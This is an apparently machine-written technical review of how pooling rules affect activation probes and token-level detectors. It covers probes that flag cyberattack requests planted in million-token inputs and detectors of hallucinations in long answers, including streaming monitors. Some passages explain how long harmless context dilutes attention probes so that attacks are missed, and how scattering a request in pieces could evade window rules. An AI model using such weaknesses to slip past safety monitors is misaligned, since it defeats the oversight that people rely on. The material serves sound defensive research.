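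4. The probe adds the heads' highest scores to get the combined score.

An attention probe shares its first two steps with MultiMax, but in the third it takes a weighted average of each head's scores instead of the maximum. Suppose a probe has two heads and a text has three tokens. The first head's scores are 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3, and the second head's are −1.0, 0.1 and 0.9. MultiMax adds each head's highest score, 1.5 and 0.9, to get 2.4, even though the two scores come from different tokens. Adding the two heads' scores at each token and then taking the maximum would give 1.6.

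Adding harmless text can't reduce a MultiMax score if the request's token scores stay the same. They stay exactly the same when the request comes before the added text, because a language model's activations depend only on earlier tokens, but they can change when the request comes after it.

The weakness is that each head's maximum can rise but never fall as the text gets longer. If the H heads were independent, their sum would rise by H times the increase for one head, while its random variation would grow only by a factor of √H. The shift in harmless scores relative to their normal variation would therefore be proportional to √H, or 1.4 times as large with 20 heads as with 10. This could partly explain why doubling the heads raised the false-positive rate on long texts from 7.76% to 82.14%. Luck in the choice of seed probably contributed too, since results for several MultiMax designs varied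 a lot between seeds.

### Attention inside a ten-token window

The rolling-window attention probe keeps the learned weights but limits how many tokens compete for them. At each position t, it looks at the latest 10 tokens. For one head, the window's score is

v̄ₜ = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ

where the sums run over the window, vⱼ is the head's score for token j, and aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ) is its unnormalised attention weight. The combined score is the highest v̄ₜ in the text. The published formula covers one head and leaves open whether the probe adds the heads together before or after taking the maximum.

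In the earlier example, a request token had 403 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a window with one request token and nine ordinary tokens, the request token gets 98% of the weight however long the rest of the text is, so the window avoids the attention probe's dilution.

A window can also raise false alarms that attention over the whole text would avoid. For example, a window might hold ten harmless tokens, one with a score of 4 and the other nine with scores of −4. If the first token has an attention advantage of 3, it gets 20 times the weight of each of the others, or 69% of the total, and the window's score is 1.5. With attention over 900,000 tokens, the same token would have almost no influence. In this study, the false-positive rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.23%.

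The researchers selected this probe for later experiments. They used a 10-token window by default and report no comparison of window lengths on long inputs, so the result doesn't show that 10 tokens is best. A planted request is probably much longer than 10 tokens, and a longer window might give fewer false alarms if the request's token scores stay high throughout.

### Changing the rule only at test time

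MultiMax can be used in testing on a probe trained with a different rule. One version in the table was trained as an ordinary attention probe and used the maximum only in testing. It missed none of the long attacks but flagged 43.97% of the long harmless inputs, while the 10-head probe trained with the maximum flagged 7.76%.

Switching from an attention-weighted average in training to a maximum at test time can fail because training does little to lower the scores of tokens with almost no weight. A harmless token with a score of 8 and a weight of 0.0001 adds only 0.0008 to a head's average, so it barely affects the training loss. The maximum doesn't use the weights, so at test time the same token can set the head's score to 8 by itself.

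The EMA probe also uses a different rule at test time than in training, which causes false alarms in a similar way. Training with the mean rule keeps the average score of a harmless text low but allows a few tokens to score high. At test time, those few tokens can raise a false alarm because the EMA's equivalent width at α = 0.5 is only three tokens.

However, a mismatch between the training and test rules doesn't always do this much damage. The probe trained with rolling-window attention and tested with MultiMax had a false-positive rate of 1.85% on long texts, compared with 7.76% when MultiMax was used for both training and testing. In rolling-window training, the highest-scoring ten-token window determined each harmless text's score, so training could push down high scores wherever they dominated a window. The training rule probably needs to penalise isolated high scores in harmless text,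 whether or not it matches the test rule.

### The same probes with stricter thresholds

The 43.97% is also partly due to the threshold. In an earlier version of the analysis, Kramár and colleagues gave misses a fifth of the weight, which led to higher thresholds. The next table compares the long-input results under the two weightings. The choice of seed also depends on the weighting, so the two results for a design may come from differently trained probes.

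| Design | FPR and miss rate, main weighting | FPR and miss rate, stricter weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean rule | 0.5% and 99.13% | 0.0% and 100% |
| Linear, EMA then maximum | 13.55% and 1.73% | 4.19% and 4.76% |
| Attention | 0.0% and 87.88% | 0.0% and 92.21% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in testing | 43.97% and 0.0% | 3.82% and 2.16% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 7.76% and 0.4% | 3.33% and 3.90% |
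| MultiMax, 20 heads | 82.14% and 0.0% | 23.40% and 0.87% |
| Rolling-window attention | 1.23% and 3.03% | 0.37% and 9.96% |
| Rolling-window attention in training, MultiMax in testing | 1.85% and 1.73% | 0.49% and 4.76% |

With the stricter weighting, the attention probe that switched to the maximum after training did about as well on long inputs as the one trained with the maximum. Much of the poor performance in the first table therefore came from a threshold that was too low for long text. Short validation prompts couldn't reveal this, because the probe's false-positive rate on short test prompts was only 1.88%. The higher threshold also raised the probe's miss rate on short attacks from 8.35% to 24.13%.

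In the second table, the EMA probe and the rolling-window probe tested with MultiMax both missed 4.76% of the long attacks under the stricter weighting, but the EMA probe's false alarm rate was more than eight times as high (4.19% against 0.49%). Rolling-window attention with the main weighting also had fewer false alarms and fewer misses than the EMA and 10-head MultiMax probes with the stricter weighting. These comparisons are better evidence for the window design than the first table, where each probe balances false alarms against misses differently.

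Kramár and colleagues rank the designs by a weighted average of the errors on nine test sets. They state weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 2 for false alarms on cybersecurity prompts that resemble attacks, and 5 for misses. However, the published totals match a weight of 2 for misses, to within rounding, instead of the stated 5. This difference reverses the order of the two linear probes. The published totals put the mean rule ahead of the EMA, at 6.18% against 8.63%, but with a weight of 5 the totals would be about 12.3% for the mean and 8.5% for the EMA.

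### Training on long inputs instead

Adding long inputs to the training set cut an attention probe's miss rate on long inputs from 87.88% to 1.34%, with a false-positive rate of 1.17%. The probe presumably learned to give harmful tokens the larger weight advantage over other tokens that long inputs require.

Training on long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, and most of the extra cost comes from moving data, not calculation. For a model with 8,192 entries per activation, such as Llama-3.3-70B, a single 900,000-token input produces 7.4 billion numbers, or about 15 gigabytes at two bytes each. The full set of activations didn't fit in the memory of the researchers' accelerator chips, so they had to build a system to swap data in and out. Rolling-window attention had almost the same false-positive rate without any long training inputs. Its miss rate was somewhat higher,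 at 3.03%, but the difference is well within the uncertainty of such a small test.

The researchers also searched for better designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly, building on the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it generated about 2,500 designs. The two designs the researchers kept for testing both use separate maxima, as MultiMax does, and the final one also uses the lowest value of each feature. That final design had a false-positive rate of 1.72% on long inputs and missed 4.76% of the long attacks. Because the search used error rates on some long inputs as feedback, these results are weaker evidence of generalisation from short texts alone than the rolling-window results are.

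### Seeds, significance and second checks

The researchers compared designs by resampling the 100 seeds and selecting the best on validation data each time. Rolling-window attention had a lower total test error than both linear probes in every resample, and than the attention probe in over 99.6% of them. It beat the final AlphaEvolve design in only 51% of resamples and its own variant tested with MultiMax in 48%, so the study doesn't establish which of the three is best. These comparisons use the total error on all nine test sets, not just the long inputs. For probes, they account for variation between seeds but not for the limited number of test inputs.

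Short validation prompts are also a poor guide to which training seed will work on long inputs. The attention probe that the researchers selected using short validation data had a total test error of 3.5%, but the best of its 100 seeds had 1.8%. An 88% miss rate on long attacks adds about 1.5 percentage points to the total by itself, so the best seed almost certainly missed far fewer of them.

False alarms on long inputs matter less if a second, stronger classifier checks every flagged input, but the checks take more compute. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the compute for such a system as C₁ + f·C₂, where C₁ is the compute for the probe, C₂ is the compute for the second classifier, and f is the share of harmless inputs that the probe sends to the second classifier. If the second classifier uses as much compute as the monitored model and the probe uses 0.1% of that, the EMA probe's false-positive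 rates in the Gemini study imply a total of about 1.1% of the monitored model's compute on short inputs and about 13.7% on long ones. Kramár and colleagues sent only the inputs with uncertain scores, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a lower error than with either classifier alone, though the error bars are wide and overlap.

### Other subjects and other models

All the long-input results come from one subject, cyberattacks, and one family of models. The probes also scored only what users sent, not what the model wrote. The researchers planted each harmful request in otherwise harmless code, which favours a window rule because a short, complete request probably produces a compact group of high scores. An attacker could instead split a request into harmless-looking pieces and scatter them through the input. The study did not test this on long inputs, but even at ordinary length,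 rolling-window attention missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks, in which the harmful intent emerges gradually.

Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison on an open model, Gemma-2 9B, with public datasets on subjects such as ethics, truthfulness and news. The training and test texts came from the same sources, so length didn't change. The attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983, while the rolling-window and MultiMax versions with 10 heads each had 0.979. Training with windows and testing with the maximum gave 0.976, or 0.970 with 20 heads. These differences are small, but they are the reverse of the long-input results. If the texts in use resemble the training texts, pooling over the whole text does at least as well as using windows or the maximum.

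He and colleagues found a related pattern on open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. They compared their probe, which averages the 8 highest-scoring 16-token windows, with an earlier 16-token window probe that gives the highest-scoring windows the most weight. On conversations about chemical weapons, their probe's log-space AUROC was higher by 4.0 percentage points on Llama, 7.9 on Qwen and 1.6 on Gemma. On the high-stakes datasets of McKenzie and colleagues, the gain was at most 1.1 points, and He and colleagues' probe trailed the best baseline by up to 1.4.

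He and colleagues' weapons-related conversations averaged about 3,000 tokens and their high-stakes ones about 300. They suggest that the shorter texts give a window probe less sustained evidence. They also point to looser labelling in the high-stakes data, so length may not be the whole explanation. They blame false alarms on rules that let a few tokens dominate, including the maximum in rolling-window attention.

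Averaging the top 8 windows doesn't by itself stop a single extreme token from raising the final score, because the windows overlap. Each token lies in 16 consecutive windows, so one extreme token can raise all 8 of the highest ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a training penalty on uneven window scores within harmless conversations, which directly discourages isolated spikes.

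## Tests on long generated answers with factual errors

In the million-token tests, researchers planted a harmful request in the input. A factual error in a long answer is harder to isolate, because the model wrote the whole text and the false statement usually appears among true ones in the same style. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 try to detect such errors, called hallucinations, from token-level signals. Some use the model's activations, as a probe does, and others use only the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote.

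### Mean and max pooling on LongFact

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) compared pooling rules on answers to LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual information. Three models wrote the answers, with limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens. Raising the limit alone did not make the answers longer, so the prompt also asked for about 180 words on three aspects of the subject, or about 750 words on ten. Answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a base model that continues text instead of following instructions, grew less than the others'.

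GPT-5 mini labeled each whole answer as factual or hallucinated from its own knowledge. The detectors were trained on 934 to 986 answers per condition, with one label per answer and nothing marking where the errors were. The table gives their AUROC on test answers. The "top tenth" column is HaMI, the detector from *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, which averages the highest 10% of token scores.

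| Model | Token limit | Average length | Last token | Top tenth | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 188 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.768 | 0.781 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 391 | 0.748 | 0.818 | 0.851 | 0.861 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 256 | 237 | 0.619 | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.750 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1,024 | 922 | 0.669 | 0.716 | 0.728 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 256 | 241 | 0.655 | 0.730 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
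| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,024 | 983 | 0.720 | 0.783 | 0.742 | 0.788 |

Max pooling had the highest AUROC in all six conditions. Its lead over the mean grew from 8.1 percentage points at the shorter limit to 12.1 at the longer one on Mistral-Nemo, and from 2.8 to 4.6 on the 70B model. On the 8B model, the lead shrank from 1.3 points to 1.0. Dilution could also explain this exception. GPT-5 mini labeled 89% of that model's longer test answers as hallucinated, so errors probably filled much of each text, and averaging would weaken the signal only slightly.

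The top-tenth rule averages the 99 highest scores in a 983-token answer. It nearly matched max pooling on the 70B model at the longer limit, did about as well as the mean on Mistral-Nemo, and did worse than the mean on the 8B model.

### A maximum for each learned feature

The "max" in this study is not the max rule on token scores. The detector first converts each token's activation hₜ into 256 learned features, then keeps the highest value of each feature separately:

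uₜ = ReLU(W·hₜ), vⱼ = maxₜ uₜ,ⱼ, S = Σⱼ wⱼ·vⱼ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training finds the matrix W and the weights wⱼ. One feature's highest value might come from token 40 and another's from token 700, so the probe can flag an answer even if no single token looks suspicious.

The mean version instead averages each feature over the answer. As with a linear probe, this gives the same result as averaging the token scores, so the mean column shows the ordinary mean rule applied to a small neural network's scores.

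The max version is most similar to MultiMax, but has 256 heads instead of 10. A MultiMax score can't fall as harmless text is added. In the max version, the weights wⱼ can be negative, so a feature that responds to well-supported statements could lower the score of a long correct answer and prevent a false alarm. Fujikawa and Sato did not test whether this happens.

Varying the number of features shows how much the separate maxima contribute. With only one feature, the detector is the max rule on token scores if that feature's weight is positive. On questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.833 with one feature and 0.924 with 256. For the 70B model it was 0.691 and 0.944. These answers average 9 and 25 tokens, and there is no such comparison on LongFact. The LongFact results are therefore good evidence for keeping many separate maxima, but weaker evidence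 for taking the highest token score.

Whether max pooling beats the mean also depends on whether pooling comes before or after the network. On four short-answer benchmarks with three models each, max pooling over the learned features beat the mean in all twelve cases. When Fujikawa and Sato instead took the maximum of each raw activation entry and then applied the network, max pooling did worse than the mean in nine of the twelve.

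Dilution can also weaken training. Fujikawa and Sato compare the gradients, which determine how training changes the detector, under max and mean pooling. They assume that each feature is zero except at a few informative tokens, at most s of an answer's T tokens. The squared size of the gradient is then larger under max pooling by a factor that grows like (T/s)². With 10 informative tokens out of 1,000, that factor is on the order of 10,000, so a long answer with one short error changes the detector very little under mean pooling. The result covers only hallucinated answers and compares the two rules at the same parameter values, so it does not prove that max pooling trains faster overall.

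### How reliable the LongFact gaps are

Several conditions had very few hallucinated answers. At the longer limit, the training set contained 69 from Mistral-Nemo and 35 from the 70B model. The 70B test set contained 75, which gives an AUROC near 0.79 a 95% interval of about ±0.06. The uncertainty may be larger, because the test set has five answers to each question and the 75 hallucinated answers could come from as few as 15 questions. The 70B model's results therefore can't show whether max pooling or the top-tenth rule works better.

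The 12.1-point gap on Mistral-Nemo is too large to be this kind of chance variation. It is less certain that the gap grew from 8.1 points, because each AUROC at the longer limit is uncertain by four or five points.

The max and mean detectors also used different layers of the model. Fujikawa and Sato chose each detector's layer by its results at the shorter limit. On Mistral-Nemo, they chose layer 8 for max pooling and layer 18 for mean pooling. On the 70B model, they chose layers 76 and 36. Part of the difference on LongFact may therefore come from the activations rather than the pooling. On the short-answer benchmarks, the two rules mostly used the same layer or neighbouring ones, and max pooling's average lead was only 1.5 to 2.1 points.

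The labels are another reason for caution. When Mistral-Nemo's answers became four times as long, the share that GPT-5 mini judged hallucinated fell from 20% to 10% of the test set, and for the 70B model it fell from 13% to 5%. If the judge had marked every answer with at least one false statement, longer answers should have been labeled hallucinated more often. The longer prompt may have led the models to make safer claims, but GPT-5 mini may also have missed small errors in a long text or not counted them. It agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 short answers to TruthfulQA questions, but that result doesn't carry over to thousand-token answers judged without a reference. The answers labeled hallucinated may mostly contain serious or repeated errors, which every rule can detect more easily than a single wrong date.

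Fujikawa and Sato warn that the prompts and class balance changed along with length, so the changes in AUROC can't be attributed to length alone.

### From entities to answers

Training on labelled tokens avoids relying on one vague label for a whole text. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label individual entities in long answers, such as names, dates and citations, as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. They counted the last two as hallucinated.

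They then trained a linear probe on activations from about 95% of the way through the model. An entity's score is the highest probability that the probe gives to any of its tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87 for separating false entities from supported ones, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers repeatedly. Lightly fine-tuning the model alongside the probe raised the AUROC to 0.90.

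The max rule suits this task because an annotated entity is often longer than the actual error. In "born in 2002", only the final "02" may be wrong. Training therefore starts with a loss on every token and gradually shifts to a loss on only the highest-scoring token in each entity. Under the second loss, the probe has to give at least one token in a false entity a high score and every token in a supported entity a low score.

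These AUROCs are for individual entities, so they don't measure how well the probe would flag a whole answer. The obvious extension is to flag an answer if any entity's score crosses the threshold. If 1% of supported entities cross it, independently of one another, the any-alarm formula gives a 39% chance of a false alarm on an entirely correct answer with 50 entities.

An answer-level monitor would also have to either find the entities first or take the maximum over every token. The maximum is risky because, by the end of training, the loss ignores tokens outside the annotated entities, and the entity-level AUROC excludes them too. A high score on an ordinary verb could therefore trigger a flag, even though such scores didn't count against the probe in testing.

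Label errors also make it hard to measure low false-positive rates on such a dataset. When annotating Wikipedia passages with deliberately inserted errors, Claude found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as false. If a tenth of all entities were false and the same rates held, about 2.5% of the entities labelled "supported" would be false, so even a perfect probe would appear to have a false-positive rate of about 2.5%.

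### Low-confidence pairs and tails

Other detectors need no activations and no training. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, score an answer by its least confident pair of adjacent words, using the output probabilities. The calculation has three steps:

1. Average the probabilities of the tokens in each word, which gives the word's confidence q.
2. Average q over every pair of neighbouring words.
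3. Take the lowest pair average C and report −log C as the risk of an error.

This is the max of rolling means with the sign reversed and a window of two whole words. Measuring the window in words keeps its coverage similar across models that tokenize text differently.

The pair average reduces the effect of isolated low values. Suppose a rare but correct surname has a confidence of 0.05, and its neighbours have 0.95. The surname's pair averages 0.5. Two neighbouring wrong words with confidences of 0.3 average 0.3, so they rank as riskier, although the surname is the single least confident word. With a geometric mean, the surname's pair would score 0.22 and rank as riskier than the wrong words.

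Qiao and colleagues compared this pair score with the lowest single token probability and with perplexity, which averages over the whole response, on four models and four question-answering benchmarks. On the first of their two measures of correctness, the pair score beat the lowest token in 12 of the 16 combinations and perplexity in 15. With Llama-2-7B on CoQA, a conversational benchmark, the AUROCs were 0.32 for perplexity, 0.73 for the lowest token and 0.83 for the pair score. Even on short answers, light smoothing usually helped, while averaging over the whole response could do worse than chance.

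As with other window rules, longer correct answers tend to get higher risk scores, and nothing in the formula corrects for this.

A tail average uses more of the text. In *Grounding or Guessing?*, Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) average the reliability scores of the least reliable tenth of a sentence's tokens. This method, which they call tail-10 pooling, is the top-fraction rule applied to the lowest scores. Their model translates sign-language videos, and a token's reliability depends on how much the model relied on the video to produce it. The score combines changes in activations and attention when the video is removed with changes in the output probabilities.

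Tail-10 pooling uses the lowest-scoring tenth of tokens, rounded up. For a one-sentence translation, that is only the lowest token if the sentence has up to 10 tokens and the two lowest if it has 11 to 20. The AUROC for detecting translations with unsupported content ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across two datasets and two systems. The text-only baselines in the main comparison use the same pooling, so the gains over them come from the video signal and provide little evidence about the pooling rule. On long answers, this pooling would dilute short errors, as any top-fraction rule does.

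### Where in a false statement the signal lies

A rolling window helps only if several neighbouring tokens carry the signal. Snel and Oh found that the entropy signal was much stronger at the first token of a false span than at later tokens. This pattern held in four models, with 6,857 false spans in total, and for later false spans in a response as well as the first. It varied a great deal between responses, so it is not a dependable signal for any single answer.

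A likely reason is that the model is uncertain when it commits to a false claim and less uncertain afterwards. Once it has written the first part of an invented name, the rest may be easy to predict.

In the Gaussian model, an AUROC of 0.8 at the first token corresponds to a raise of 1.19 standard deviations, and an AUROC of 0.55 at each later token would correspond to a raise of 0.18. For an eight-token span, the separation is then 1.19 with the max rule and 0.86 with an eight-token window, so the window makes detection worse. The two would be equal if the later tokens had an AUROC of about 0.59. With output probabilities, a window of one token or two words is therefore a reasonable choice, and ten tokens is probably too many.

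The informative token is not always the first one an annotator marks. In the "born in 2002" example, it is the last. A window aligned with the start of the annotated span could miss it, while a maximum over the whole span would include it.

Detectors trained on activations can recognise errors beyond the first word of a false span. In one RAGTruth experiment described below, such a detector reached a token-level AUROC of 0.916 before any smoothing. False spans in RAGTruth average about nine words, so only about 11% of erroneous words come first in their span. A detector that was perfect on those words and at chance on the rest would have an AUROC of about 0.55. The trained detector must therefore recognise many later tokens too, so a longer window could help it.

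### Smoothing before taking the maximum

That detector comes from *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026), which studies answers based on retrieved documents. An open model processes the finished answer twice, once with the documents and once without. A small neural network then scores each token from the difference between its two activations, corrected for influence that reached the token through earlier parts of the answer. The detector is meant to flag text that the documents don't support, which can include true statements.

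Raw scores tend to jump between neighbouring tokens. Furumai and colleagues smooth them by assuming that each token has a hidden label, faithful or hallucinated, and that neighbouring tokens share a label with probability p. They calculate each token's probability of being hallucinated given all the scores in the answer, then use the highest probability as the answer's score. Each token's probability depends on later tokens too, so the method needs the complete answer.

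This works like a window without a fixed width. A stretch inside the answer is more likely hallucinated than not only if its logits add up to at least about 2·ln(p/(1 − p)), the penalty for switching labels at both ends. With p = 0.93, the required total is 5.2, so a ten-token span needs an average logit of about 0.5. With p = 0.993, the required total is 9.9.

In the earlier twelve-token example, smoothing with p = 0.93 cuts the spike's probability from 0.98 to 0.29 and the four-token run's highest probability from 0.73 to 0.42, so the run now ranks first. With p = 0.993, both probabilities fall below 0.01, although the run still ranks higher. Smoothing with p = 0.93 would not suppress a much stronger spike, since a single token with a logit of 10 would still have a probability of 0.99.

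Furumai and colleagues found that the best p depended on the task, and used 0.993 to locate hallucinated tokens and 0.93 to judge whole answers. They suggest that heavy smoothing spreads high scores to neighbouring tokens and distorts the maximum. Another possible reason is that heavy smoothing lowers the scores of short errors, as it does in the worked example.

Smoothing changed the results on RAGTruth's question-answering subset, with Qwen3-8B as the analysing model. Average precision summarises how many of the highest-ranked items are real errors.

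| Level | Measure | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Average precision | 0.534 | 0.594 |
| Token | AUROC | 0.916 | 0.937 |
| Whole answer | Average precision | 0.691 | 0.760 |
| Whole answer | AUROC | 0.901 | 0.908 |

At the answer level, average precision improves a lot and AUROC only a little, which would be consistent with fewer isolated spikes among the highest-scoring answers. Furumai and colleagues chose both values of p from their own sensitivity curves, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

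The smoothed maximum was competitive with detectors trained directly on answer labels but not clearly better. It had the highest average precision in four of six combinations of dataset and model, though by less than 0.005 in three of them, and the highest AUROC in two. At the token level, Furumai and colleagues had the best results in all six combinations. Their test answers were much shorter than the 1,024-token LongFact answers. They list average lengths of 686.5 and 164.0 without a unit, but these are probably character counts, since RAGTruth's answers average roughly 130 words.

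Itkin's linear probes did little better than chance on RAGTruth. They used the activations of the model that wrote each answer, without a comparison run. Furumai and colleagues pooled answers from several models with different error rates, so their detectors may partly recognise a model's style. The two results can't both be typical of how much probes detect, and nobody has tested the two approaches on the same answers.

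### False alarms at one threshold

The table summarises the signals and rules.

| Work | Signal | Rule | Unit scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujikawa and Sato | Activations | Highest value of each learned feature, then a weighted sum | Whole answer |
| Obeso and colleagues | Activations | Highest token score | Entity |
| Furumai and colleagues | Activations, with and without documents | Smoothing, then highest token score | Token and whole answer |
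| Qiao and colleagues | Output probabilities | Least confident pair of adjacent words | Whole answer |
| Snel and Oh | Output probabilities | None | Token |
| Hamidullah and colleagues | Activations, attention and output probabilities | Average of the least reliable tenth | Sentence |

None of the results described here shows how the false-positive rate of one fixed threshold changes with answer length. Most are AUROCs, which can stay high while that rate rises. Hamidullah and colleagues use a fixed threshold of 0.5, but they report accuracy over whole datasets of single sentences. An operator therefore can't infer from max pooling's lead on LongFact how many correct thousand-token answers a threshold set on 250-token answers would flag.

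The LongFact test sets are large enough to show clearly whether the max rule flags a larger share of factual answers when the answers are longer. For the 70B model, they contain 1,222 answers judged factual at the shorter limit and 1,396 at the longer one. If length made no difference, a threshold that flags 1% of the shorter answers would flag about 14 of the longer ones. Under the max rule, it would flag about 56 if the stretches of an answer were independent, because the longer answers have four times as many tokens.

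The prompts differed between the two limits, so a better-controlled test would score the same long, correct answers after 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens. The start of a correct answer is also correct, and a token's activation doesn't depend on later tokens, so one pass through the model would give the scores at every length.

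## Rules used while the model is still writing

A probe scores each token as soon as the model produces it, so a monitor can interrupt a response before the user has seen all of it. But the monitor can use only the tokens produced so far, and it can't undo a false alarm that has stopped a harmless answer. These limits affect which rules are practical and how often they raise false alarms.

### Stopping at the first crossing is a maximum

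Let Sₜ be the combined score of the first t tokens under some rule. A streaming monitor compares each Sₜ with the threshold τ and stops at the first one above it, so it flags a response exactly when the highest of S₁, …, Sₙ exceeds τ. The monitor therefore applies a max rule to the running scores, even if each Sₜ is an average, and each new token adds another chance of a false alarm, as in the any-alarm formula.

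Some rules flag the same responses during streaming as they do on finished text, because their scores never fall as the text gets longer. This is true of the highest token score, the highest window average, the highest EMA value and, after the first k tokens, the average of the k highest scores. The mean, the last-token score, the quantile and attention pooling can all rise and then fall, so a harmless response might cross the threshold halfway through and still end below it. The false-positive rate (FPR) of such a rule on finished responses therefore understates its FPR in streaming.

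In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for their reimplementation of the Kelp safeguard, which monitors the activations of the model writing the response. The streaming test counted a response as flagged if its score crossed 0.5 at any token.

| Model | Dataset | FPR, finished response | FPR, streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | WildGuard | 2.6% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | S-Eval | 9.2% | 10.9% |
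| Llama-3.1-8B | WildGuard | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | S-Eval | 7.7% | 12.2% |
| InternLM3-8B | WildGuard | 3.7% | 6.7% |
| InternLM3-8B | S-Eval | 3.6% | 7.8% |

The streaming rate was higher in all six cases and more than twice as high in three of them.

Garg and colleagues' own detector avoids most of this gap. It estimates a hazard qₜ for each token and computes a running risk, Rₜ = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ). This is the any-alarm formula with a separate probability for each token. The risk never falls, and training compares its final value with the response's label, so the detector is trained on the same score that triggers a stop. Its streaming FPR was lower than the FPR of its separate finished-response score in five of the six cases.

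If the risk can never fall, the hazards on harmless tokens must still be smaller in longer text to avoid a false flag. If every harmless token had a hazard of 0.1%, the risk would pass 0.5 after 693 tokens. Garg and colleagues sorted the safe responses into five equal groups by length, and both detectors made most of their S-Eval false positives in the longest group. The false positive rate in that group was therefore more than four times the average of the other groups. Length might not be the only cause, because longer responses may cover more sensitive subjects.

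### How long each rule takes to react

Smoothing reduces false alarms from isolated spikes, but it also delays correct stops. Suppose ordinary tokens have a logit of −4, harmful ones have a logit of 4 and there is no noise. If the threshold is 2, a smoothed score must rise three quarters of the way from −4 to 4 before the monitor stops. The mean over a 16-token window reaches 2 when 12 of the tokens are harmful.

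A running mean over the whole text would be impractical at that threshold, because harmful tokens would have to make up three quarters of the response to raise a flag. Its threshold in the table is much lower, at −3.5.

| Rule | After 200 ordinary tokens | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| EMA, α = 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 16-token window | 12 | 12 | 12 |
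| EMA, α = 0.1 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 40-token window | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Running mean, threshold −3.5 | 14 | 67 | 667 |

Each entry is the number of harmful tokens the model writes before the monitor stops it. For the running mean, this number grows in proportion to the length of the preceding text, so a harmful passage late in a long response could end before the monitor reacts. False alarms from the running mean are most likely near the start of a response, as in Goel and colleagues' plots.

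For short factual errors, a delay of a dozen tokens can remove most of the benefit of stopping early. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) describes a hallucination monitor whose score crosses its threshold within about 1.2 tokens of the start of an error. Stopping there saved an average of 18.4 tokens on responses with errors, but a 12-token delay would have cut the saving to about 8. The monitor's precision on tokens in false entities was 71.8%, so more than a quarter of the tokens it marked were not errors. The paper notes that a developer would have to track false interruptions before using the score to stop responses.

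### Training on windows with a softmax-weighted loss

The 2025 EMA probe was trained using averages over whole texts, which allow a few harmless tokens to have high scores. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a linear probe that Anthropic trained specifically for streaming. At each token, its input is the activations from all the model's layers, joined into one vector. Each training conversation is labeled only as harmful (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0), with no marker for where the harmful content begins.

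During training, the probe's logits are averaged over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Each window then has its own loss, ℓₜ, which measures how far the probability σ(z̄ₜ) is from the label. It equals −ln σ(z̄ₜ) for a harmful conversation and −ln(1 − σ(z̄ₜ)) for a harmless one. The total loss is a weighted sum:

L = Σₜ wₜ·ℓₜ, where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τₛ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ/τₛ)

The sums start at the first full window, and the temperature τₛ is 1. A conversation shorter than 16 tokens gets one prediction from the average of all its tokens. Unlike in softmax pooling, the weights apply to the losses, and the probe still makes a prediction at every token.

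The weights solve a problem that arises when a harmful conversation begins harmlessly. If two conversations share their first 200 tokens and only one then becomes harmful, the probe must give both beginnings the same scores, because activations don't depend on later tokens. With equal weights, the harmful conversation's label would push those scores up and the harmless one's would push them down, so the best compromise would be a probability of 0.5 throughout the beginning. With softmax weights, windows that already have low logits get almost no weight in the harmful conversation, so the probe can treat the beginning as harmless.

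Suppose a harmful conversation has 80 windows at a logit of −4 followed by 20 at 3, ignoring the gradual change between them. The 80 harmless windows get 0.4% of the total weight, and the loss is 0.06. With equal weights, the loss would be 3.2, almost all of it from the harmless beginning.

In a harmless conversation, the same weights concentrate the loss on the windows that would cause a false alarm. If 90 windows have a logit of −4 and ten have a logit of 3, those ten get 99% of the weight and the loss is 3.0, compared with 0.3 under equal weights. Weighting by the logit's absolute value would work less well, because it would also penalise confident "harmless" predictions made before the harmful content appears.

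Softmax weighting still becomes less effective as texts get longer, for the same reason attention pooling does. If the harmless conversation had 20,000 windows at −4 instead of 90, the ten high windows would get only 35% of the weight, and the loss would fall to about 1.1. The design therefore reduces the dilution of training on long texts but does not eliminate it.

At run time, an exponential moving average (EMA) replaces the 16-token window because it stores one number instead of sixteen. This is mostly a matter of convenience, since sixteen numbers take up very little memory. An EMA with α of about 0.12 removes as much noise as a 16-token window and, in the delay example, also needs 12 tokens to react. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did not try training with an EMA.

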